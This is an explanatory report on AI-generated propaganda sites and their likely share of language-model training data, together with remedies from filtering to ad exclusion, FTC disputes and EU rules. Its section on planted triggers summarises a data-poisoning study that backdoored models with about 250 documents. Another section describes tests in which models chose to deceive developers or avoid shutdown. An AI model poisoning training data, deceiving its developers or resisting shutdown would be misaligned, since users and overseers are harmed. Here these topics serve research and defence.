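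Pravda's output is very small compared with a training corpus. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a multilingual European model. If the average article has 500 tokens,

3.6 million × 500 = 1.8 billion tokens

The whole network's text would make up 0.012% of a 15-trillion-token corpus, or about one token in 8,300, before any filtering. The 40,000 English articles that Common Crawl had archived by November 2025 would make up one token in 750,000. A single commercial content farm, the French site that copied about 6,000 articles a day, would produce 1.1 billion tokens in a year, more than half as much as the whole network.

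However, a model's answer on a subject depends mainly on the training documents about that subject, not on the whole corpus. The document counts in this table are invented to show how much the share can vary.

| Subject | Documents from other sources | Documents from the network | Network's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The war in Ukraine | 5,000,000 | 50,000 | 1% |
| A Ukrainian regional official | 2,000 | 200 | 9% |
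| An invented weapons laboratory | 5 | 300 | 98% |

A site that publishes 16 articles about one candidate for a minor office could have a similar advantage. But the failed test with Reliable Russian News suggests that a model may not learn anything from a site, even one that accounts for a large share of the text on a topic.

Languages with little text on the web are more exposed. Li and colleagues found that state media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb's multilingual corpus, 8.3% of the Turkmen pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. In English the share was between 0.2% and 0.6% in each crawl. The figures include independent public broadcasters as well as government-controlled outlets, and those broadcasters account for the entire 7.7% share in Norwegian Nynorsk.

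### What state media does to models

The best evidence that published text can slant a model comes from research on state-controlled media. People wrote much of that media before language models existed. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines six studies, five of them about China.

Researchers searched the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus, for long overlaps with about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the government had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share with matches ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a list of official domains would have missed most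 of them.

The researchers also checked whether commercial models had been trained on this material. They gave the models the first 10 words of 20-word phrases distinctive of state media. The models completed between 3% and 10% of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of the Chinese web in general.

To test cause and effect, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta with little Chinese in its original training data, on Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to questions in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates had a weaker effect, and a random sample of Chinese web pages had the weakest. When the researchers asked whether China was an autocracy, the original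 model answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country.

That experiment shows that the text can cause a slant, but it probably exaggerates the size of the effect in ordinary training. The model was trained on the scripted articles in a block at the end, whereas in a developer's corpus they would be scattered among billions of other documents.

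The remaining studies looked for the same slant in commercial models. Nine people compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, but only about 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, when the questions were not about China. The difference also appeared with questions from real users. Across 37 countries that each contain most of the speakers of their main language, models' answers in that language tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free.

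Chinese speakers may simply write more favourably about China than English speakers do, regardless of what the state publishes, and that could explain some of the gap between languages. The researchers acknowledge that each study has other possible explanations and base their conclusion on all six together. The audits used models from 2023 and 2024, but Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated the phrase test on current models and found that they completed state media phrases at substantially higher rates, so newer models are evidently still learning from this material.

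Waight and colleagues expect an institution's influence to be strongest if it publishes a lot on a subject, repeats the same wording, and uses a language with little other text. Pravda meets the first two conditions, and perhaps the third in some of its languages. AI rewriting reduces the repetition of wording, so CopyCop's rewrites are more likely than Pravda's copies to survive deduplication, but a model may be less likely to memorise a recognisable phrase from them.

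The comparison with China is also limited by scale. A government that has controlled newspapers for decades and can censor its critics both increases the amount of text that supports its views and reduces the amount that opposes them, while the operator of a few hundred websites can only add supporting text.

### Planted triggers

Far fewer documents can plant a hidden behaviour in a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They put a fixed number of harmful documents into the training data. About 250 were enough to make every size of model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared, but 100 were not. The largest model needed no more harmful documents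 than the smallest, although it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

DFRLab cites this result as a reason to worry about propaganda in training data, but training a model to respond to a trigger phrase is very different from changing its answers about a topic. The experiment used a phrase that the models would not otherwise encounter, so no other text taught them a different response to it. A false claim about Ukraine has to compete with all the other text about Ukraine in the training data. The number of documents needed to change the model's answer should therefore depend on how much competing text there is, so the corpus's size and the topic's rarity matter for slant.

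Ordinary tests can miss a planted trigger, because the model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger phrase. A slant appears in answers to ordinary questions, so Waight and colleagues could measure it. A trigger might suit a saboteur, but it would be of little use to a partisan site, because voters would never type the phrase.

The 250 documents were also guaranteed to be in the training data, whereas an outsider's documents would first have to be collected by the crawl and pass the filters. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text weakened a planted behaviour, though slowly and by varying amounts.

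### Stories about misbehaving AI

A news site that publishes stories about dangerous AI could in principle influence how later AI systems behave. Models learn from text about AI, including science fiction and safety research, and might come to act like the systems it describes. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

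| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| The normal amount | 45% | 40% |
| Almost nothing | 31% | 22% |
| Normal amount plus stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Normal amount plus stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The added stories covered situations like those in the main questions but not those in the second set, where extra stories about bad AI made no difference. Even on the main questions, 51% is about what a model would score by choosing at random. The evidence that good examples help is much stronger than the evidence that more bad ones do harm, although removing nearly all discussion of AI also helped.

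Production models go through further training to make them helpful and safe, so Tice and colleagues repeated the test after such training. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI still did best. When both models were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, it made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the normal model. The model trained on extra stories about bad AI now also did better than the normal one. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away if a model has already been trained on many examples of it.

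The added stories made up about 1% of the training text. One percent of a 15-trillion-token corpus would be 150 billion tokens, or 300 million articles of 500 tokens each. Pravda would need more than 80 years to publish that many at its 2024 rate. The Editorial's invented story about AI and 47 newspapers, or the 14 or so articles about AI on Acutus, could hardly have a measurable effect of this kind.

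### When reputable publishers block crawlers

Publishers that block AI crawlers protect their work, but they also change the mix of pages that crawlers still collect. Li and colleagues measured this for state-funded media, which they divided into outlets that governments control, such as RT, and independent ones, such as the BBC. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state-funded media pages in English crawls in 2013, about 60% from late 2016 to mid-2024, and 93% by mid-2025. The researchers attribute the rise after mid-2024 to publishers opting out, because the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while the number from controlled outlets changed much less.

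The 93% figure needs some care because the researchers applied each outlet's 2025 label to every year. The 2025 labels reclassified the US government's broadcasters, including Voice of America, from independent to controlled. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share still rose from 33% to 82%.

State media of both kinds also shrank from 0.36% of all English pages in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying the shares shows that controlled outlets grew from about 0.14% of all pages to 0.18%. Most of the change in balance since 2024 therefore came from the loss of independent reporting. A model trained on these crawls would be exposed to little more propaganda than before, but to far fewer articles that contradict it.

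The study did not count private newspapers, many of which also block AI crawlers. The effect on a particular model depends on where its developer gets news. A large company can pay publishers for their archives, while a small developer that relies on Common Crawl has to train without them. Operators of propaganda sites have a strong incentive to allow crawlers, as Pravda and Acutus did.

### Keeping the text out

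The most direct defence is to exclude known sites from the training data. The developers of TildeOpen removed Russian state propaganda, partly by using a list of domains that Latvia's media regulator had restricted. They knew of no earlier model whose developers had done this. A list works well against a network that keeps its domains for years, but less well when operators register new ones for $10 or when other sites copy the text, as happened with most of the Chinese material that Waight and colleagues traced.

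Developers could also exclude sites that are mostly machine-written, whoever runs them, using a method like He and Govindan's. Running a leading chatbot on every page of a 2.7-billion-page crawl would cost about $73 million, at the $27 per 1,000 documents that Desai and colleagues paid for GPT-6.1 Sol. A developer could instead have a large model label a sample and train a small program to imitate its labels, as Penedo and colleagues did to score text for educational value. Their small program needed 6,000 hours of processor time to process all 15 trillion tokens.

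The choice of detector would affect which news a model learns from. Desai and colleagues ran several detectors on 1,000 American news articles and opinion pieces from 10 and 11 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 flagged 95% of the articles that Pangram labelled AI, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 78%. A detector would also remove accurate AI-assisted articles and leave in human-written propaganda, so it is a better defence against declining quality than against slant.

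Text from before 2022 contains almost no language model output. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of pages with AI text rose by only 0.2 percentage points a year between January 2019 and February 2023. The supply is large, since the pre-2023 crawls that Mohri and colleagues sampled contain 240 trillion tokens. Training on this older text guards against model collapse by keeping human writing in the mixture. But it does not cover recent events, such as the 2026 midterms, and it includes decades of state media.

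For newer text, a developer can favour sources whose origin is clear, such as publishers who supply articles under contract. Visokay and colleagues' results suggest that the number of links to a site is also a useful guide. In August 2026, AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked domains, compared with 11.6% of pages from the most-linked ones and about 6% of pages from American government and university domains. Favouring well-linked sites would exclude many content farms, but it would also exclude small local newspapers and give more weight to large institutions.

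*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites research showing that keeping a high enough proportion of real data is critical to a model's stability. Developers have a commercial reason to keep enough real data, because a model that writes badly loses customers. They have less reason to look for a slant on a subject that few customers ask about, in a language that few of their staff read.

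### What developers could disclose

Outsiders can test whether a model has memorised a text, but a negative result does not prove that the text was absent from the training data. Penedo and colleagues note that even companies that publish their models often release almost nothing about the training data. Waight and colleagues could not say what the commercial models in their study had been trained on.

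A developer could settle much of this by publishing how many tokens it kept from each domain after filtering, how often the model saw them, and how it removed duplicates. Researchers could then look up Pravda, CopyCop and the sites on NewsGuard's list, calculate each network's share of the text on a given subject, and see whether newspapers' blocking of crawlers had left gaps. Some developers may object that such a list would help competitors or show the sites' operators how to evade the filters. Those developers could let independent auditors search the corpus instead.

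Even complete records would show only what a model was trained on, not whether the sites changed its answers. To test that, a developer would have to train two models that differed only in whether the corpus included the sites, then ask both about claims the sites had made and similar claims they had not. Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours of processor time each, so a large company could easily run the test on models of that size. If the answers differed only on subjects where the sites supplied most of the text, developers would know to concentrate their filtering on those subjects.

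## What advertisers, platforms and governments do about the sites

Filtering training data protects only future models. Advertisers, search and social media platforms, chatbot companies and governments can act against the sites now by cutting off their income or readers, or by exposing who operates them. Most of these measures work better against content farms that need advertising income than against partisan sites with a sponsor.

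### Exclusion lists for advertisers

An exclusion list names the domains where a brand does not want its ads. When a page offers an ad slot for auction, the brand's buying software checks the domain against the list and does not bid if it finds a match. In March 2026 NewsGuard made its list of AI content farms available as an exclusion list on The Trade Desk, a large ad-buying platform. As an example of what brands pay for without such a list, NewsGuard cited a content farm called News 24, which falsely claimed that Coca-Cola had threatened to withdraw its Super Bowl sponsorship over the choice of halftime performer. Coca-Cola does not sponsor the Super Bowl. The story carried ads for Expedia, AT&T and YouTube.

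There is little evidence yet on how much income the sites have lost. NewsGuard's list kept growing after March, but better detection could explain the growth even if exclusion was working.

Exclusion would have to be nearly complete to put a successful operator out of business. If it cut ad income by 90%, from $5 to 50 cents per 1,000 views, an article that cost 1.9 cents and drew 12 views would lose 1.3 cents. But a day in Google Discover that once earned $2,000 would still earn $200, enough to cover the losses on about 15,000 such articles.

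Google could have more effect by closing the AdSense accounts that collect the money. One account can serve many sites, and a few hundred operators run most of the French ones. An operator can replace a domain for $10, but to open a new account they have to find someone else to receive the payments.

A brand can also use an inclusion list and advertise only on sites it has approved. This keeps its money away from undiscovered content farms, but also from small newspapers that nobody has reviewed.

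### The dispute over NewsGuard's ratings

American regulators have restricted how advertising agencies use such lists. In April 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and eight states accused the agency groups WPP, Publicis and Dentsu of colluding since 2018 to impose common "brand safety" standards. The FTC argued that agencies should compete over how they protect brands, and that the shared standards had cut off funding for disfavoured political views. PPC Land's *FTC sues WPP, Publicis and Dentsu over brand safety collusion* quotes evidence from the complaint that the agency group IPG told its rivals in 2022 it was using NewsGuard to avoid sites that failed as "a reputable/quality news source". According to the complaint, an industry official also cited the conservative site Breitbart as a reason to widen the definition of misinformation.

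The quotations suggest that competitors discussed their policies with each other, but the agencies settled, so no court ruled on whether they broke the law. Havas settled later, and all six of the largest agency groups are now under similar FTC orders.

The orders allow some exclusion of sites. According to MediaPost's *FTC Targets Brand Safety*, agencies may not direct ads based on a third party's journalistic standards, or use lists to distinguish between publishers, unless a client expressly asks. Proskauer's *Ad Deal Signals Viewpoint Suppression Is a Risk* adds that an agency may not offer one client's list to another. A large brand can still request NewsGuard's data or license it directly. A small advertiser that has never heard of content farms is unlikely to ask. It is also unclear whether a list of undisclosed AI sites counts as a list based on journalistic standards.

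NewsGuard says that the FTC is punishing it for protected speech. The FTC demanded the company's records in May 2025, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages before suing in February 2026. The FTC dropped the demand that April, saying that its settlement with the agencies had made the records unnecessary. A judge then refused to suspend the restrictions while the case continued, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. In October, appeal judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

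Part of the record supports NewsGuard's claim that the government singled it out. The FTC approved the merger of Omnicom and IPG on condition that the combined company not use third-party news ratings. R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* points out that the first draft lacked this condition, and that Newsmax, a conservative outlet with a low NewsGuard score, had filed a 14-page comment asking the FTC to make the merger terms cover NewsGuard.

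Conservatives argue that NewsGuard's ratings of news sites are biased. Before becoming FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson wrote that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. In *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*, Sibarium (2026) reported that NewsGuard rated China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, more than twice as reliable as Newsmax. He also reported that NewsGuard co-founder Steven Brill had suggested in 2020 that the New York Post's story about Hunter Biden's laptop was a hoax.

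NewsGuard replies that its criteria are public and apolitical. In its petition against the FTC's demand, it also pointed to critics on the left, including Consortium News, whose defamation suit a court dismissed. The criticism from the left and the dismissed suit do not show that its ratings are fair, because a rating system can anger both sides and still favour one, and a defamation suit can fail even if the rating is wrong. The China Daily comparison is also inconclusive, because a state newspaper could do well on procedures such as naming its owner and still leave out whatever its government wants hidden. A better test would be to have people of different political views apply NewsGuard's criteria to the same outlets and compare their scores.

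NewsGuard's list of AI content farms requires less political judgement than its reliability scores, so a mistake in Newsmax's score would be weak evidence that the analysts had misclassified News 24.

### Google's enforcement

Google bans content made mainly to manipulate search rankings, whether people or AI wrote it. It told Waugh that it keeps Search "99% spam-free", but gave no such figure for Discover.

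False stories that do get into Google Discover can be visible to millions of people. *Google promises Discover 'fix' as more fake AI stories top rankings* (Waugh, 2025) described one about free television licences for Britons over 60, which was visible to 2.95 million people, and another about bus passes, which was visible to 1.85 million. The web address of the first had apparently once belonged to a solar power project. Google promised a fix for this type of spam, and PYMNTS's *AI Fake News Found Its Perfect Home in Google Discover* reported that the company had since deployed it. In February 2026 Google also updated Discover to show less clickbait and more original and local content.

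The French audience that GESTE tracks kept growing while Google's share of the visits fell. If visits grew as fast as the audience, Google still sent the AI-written sites about 14% more visits in April 2026 than in October 2025. This does not prove the fix failed, since the sites might have grown faster without it. The February update also may not have reached France by April.

Operators who lose one domain can quickly open another. Jean-Marc Manach, who compiles the French list, told Waugh that most operators buy expired domains that Google News or Discover used to index. They write about whatever is trending on social media, then post the links in Facebook groups or pay for fake clicks so that Google's software treats the stories as popular. Press Gazette's *Google promotes fake content to millions on Discover news platform* found that Discover had also promoted brand-new domains.

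Blocking a site after its first success is usually too late. If a domain costs $10 and a good day in Discover earns $2,000, an operator breaks even when one domain in 200 has one good day before Google blocks it. Hosting and text add to the cost, and a domain with a good reputation costs more, but the margin is wide. Google would therefore gain more from checking domains before they first appear in Discover than from removing them faster.

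Some operators can still reach readers after Google removes their sites from Discover. PYMNTS described sites that asked visitors for permission to send notifications, then sent fake arrest warrants and bank alerts to anyone who agreed.

Malcolm Coles, a consultant to publishers, wants Google to limit Discover to trusted publishers or filter it much more strictly. Stricter filters could hurt small publishers. PiunikaWeb (2026), a small technology news site, wrote that it had lost its visibility in Search, Google News and Discover. Its owners launched a sister site and ran both for nearly two years. Their account shows that honest publishers, like spammers, may respond to a penalty by starting again at a new address, but it does not prove that Google made a mistake.

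Google could reduce such errors by holding back only domains that have changed both owner and subject, such as a solar project's site that now covers television licences. A person could review appeals. This rule would miss AI-generated sites on new domains, but it would not affect a newly founded local newspaper.

Search filters do little against partisan sites that get their readers through paid ads. Meta could require ads to state who owns the site they link to, which One Nation's ads did not do.

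### Source ratings in chatbots

NewsGuard has offered its ratings to AI companies since February 2023. A company can use them to remove low-rated sites from the pages its chatbot retrieves, to rank those sites lower or to show the rating beside a citation.

The evidence that blocklists keep these sites out of chatbot answers is indirect. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, ChatGPT and Gemini never linked to the Pravda network, while Copilot often did. A chatbot can evidently avoid linking to a well-known network, but the difference between the chatbots may come from their search engines rather than a blocklist.

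New sites are harder to block. ChatGPT was still citing the 37-site network more than a week after VisionHeight exposed it. Instead of blocking a site, a chatbot could show how old it is and whether its owner is known. A voter who read that the Kalamazoo Beacon was five weeks old and had no known owner would have a reason to doubt it, without the chatbot having to check whether the Beacon's claims were true.

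If several chatbots used the same private blocklist, whoever compiled it could remove a publisher from their answers without users noticing. AI companies could reduce this risk by consulting several lists, naming them publicly and telling publishers how to appeal. The French Senate wants the European Commission to apply all the EU's rules for very large platforms to AI platforms, including the duty to reduce systemic risks such as electoral manipulation.

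### The EU's disclosure duty

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required publishers to disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier, but Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* explains that they left this duty and its date unchanged. They did postpone a separate duty for AI developers. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), developers had until 2 December to make systems already on the market add machine-readable marks to their output.

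In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) interprets "public interest" broadly enough to include an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision. Readers must be able to see the label when they first open the text, so a notice in the terms of use is not enough.

Publishers don't need a label if they meet two conditions. First, a knowledgeable person must have examined the substance of the text, including its facts, or a responsible editor must have actually controlled it. Spell-checking, automated review and cursory approval do not count, and the exception no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after the editor approves the text. Second, a person or organisation must take legal responsibility for publication and give contact details that readers can easily find.

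The Wire by Acutus would probably have failed the first condition, because software checked its drafts, and corrections typically took less than a minute. The Commission gives an almost identical example of inadequate review, in which one AI system edits another's articles and a person checks them superficially.

Only honest publishers will obey the rule. The people who run CopyCop from Moscow, for example, are unlikely to label its articles because of a European fine. Readers may then trust unlabelled articles more, including some of the most deceptive ones. Even the articles that are labelled may not be read more sceptically, since Gallegos and colleagues found that labels hardly changed how persuasive a message was.

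The duty is more useful against commercial operators inside the EU. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the business federation FEDIL. A regulator does not have to prove that a story is false or that a site has a political aim. The Commission also expects publishers that have not signed its code of practice to show how they comply. At ten minutes an article, a site that publishes 6,000 articles a day would need 1,000 hours of review daily, or 125 people working eight-hour days. A regulator would have good reason to doubt such a site if it claimed the exception for human-reviewed text without that many staff.

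The requirement to name a responsible publisher may help readers of partisan sites more than the label does, because these sites mainly deceive readers about who is behind them. But a site could meet this requirement by naming a shell company, and the requirement does not apply to sites that people write. The labelling duty also does not cover a news summary that a chatbot writes for a single user, so an article's label can disappear when a chatbot summarises the article.

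### American campaign-finance rules

American federal law does not treat news stories, commentary or editorials as campaign spending unless a party, political committee or candidate owns or controls the outlet. The Federal Election Commission also considers whether the outlet was acting as a news organisation when it published them. Arizona's regulator applied a similar test to Star Spangled Media.

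Without the exemption, a newspaper that endorsed a candidate might have to report the cost of its editorial. Narrowing the exemption would also give officials more power to decide who counts as a journalist, which they could use against small or openly partisan outlets. The US Constitution also protects anonymous political writing. In McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a state ban on anonymous campaign leaflets.

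Legislators could avoid much of this problem by requiring disclosure only from groups that spend heavily to promote a site. An anonymous blogger would stay anonymous, while a group like One Nation would have to put its name prominently on every page. But the rule would miss operators who rely on chatbots to reach voters, since they don't have to pay for promotion.

### Sanctions and seizures

EU sanctions freeze a person's or company's assets in the EU and forbid anyone there to provide them with money. Sanctions work best against people who have property, customers or suppliers in Europe. They have not stopped the Pravda network. CopyCop's John Mark Dougan, whom the EU has also sanctioned, was short of money in 2026, but nobody has shown that sanctions caused this.

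American authorities have also seized domains, including some used by the Doppelganger campaign. A seizure takes away the audience and search ranking of an established address, but replacement domains are cheap.

Sanctions can punish people for publishing even though they have had no criminal trial, and a wrongful listing can do serious harm. A listed person can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. Governments can also reduce these risks by acting on evidence of state payment or direction, such as the records in Dougan's files, rather than on the opinions a site expresses.

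Sanctioning an outlet also gives AI companies a clear reason to exclude it, though the Demos audit found that some models still gave credence to a sanctioned outlet's claims.

### The French Senate's proposals

In July 2026 a Sénat inquiry proposed almost the opposite of the American approach to advertising. Ad companies would have to disclose which sites carry a brand's ads and let brands exclude disinformation sites. The state and public bodies would buy ads only if those sites were excluded. The senators also want advertisers above a certain size to disclose how much they spend on news media. If disclosure does not work, they propose incentives or even an obligation to spend more.

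Another proposal would deny official press approval to publications that use generative AI disproportionately to produce articles. This could affect former newspapers whose owners have replaced journalists with AI, since approval can bring public subsidies. It would have little effect on link farms that never sought approval. The Sénat's summary does not define "disproportionate", so a newspaper that uses AI for translation or sports results could not be sure whether it would qualify.

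The senators also proposed an independent observatory to study domestic disinformation before the next presidential election, using evidence from researchers and civil society groups. It would complement VIGINUM, which monitors foreign interference. Deciding what counts as disinformation in a domestic campaign is more contentious than tracing a foreign server, so the observatory would face some of the accusations of bias that NewsGuard has faced.

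### Which remedies fit which view

People who worry most about supply have reason to favour exclusion lists, AdSense account closures and stricter checks in Discover, because these make each new site less profitable. They also have reason to favour the EU's review requirement, since honest human review adds a cost for every article. None of these measures would do much to stop a sponsor who is willing to lose money.

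Sceptics would spend less effort on sites that nobody reads. Their argument supports helping real newsrooms, as the French proposal on advertising would, and naming the sponsors of sites that buy an audience. They would be more cautious about AI labels and public warnings, which might lower trust in accurate news without making falsehoods less persuasive.

If the sites reach the public mainly through chatbots, the most useful measures are better source selection by the chatbots and notices about a site's age and ownership. Newspapers could also let chatbots retrieve their election coverage but not train on it, so that a new partisan site is not the only source available on a local race. Excluding the sites from advertising would then matter much less, because the Pravda network and the 37 American sites do not appear to depend on ad income.
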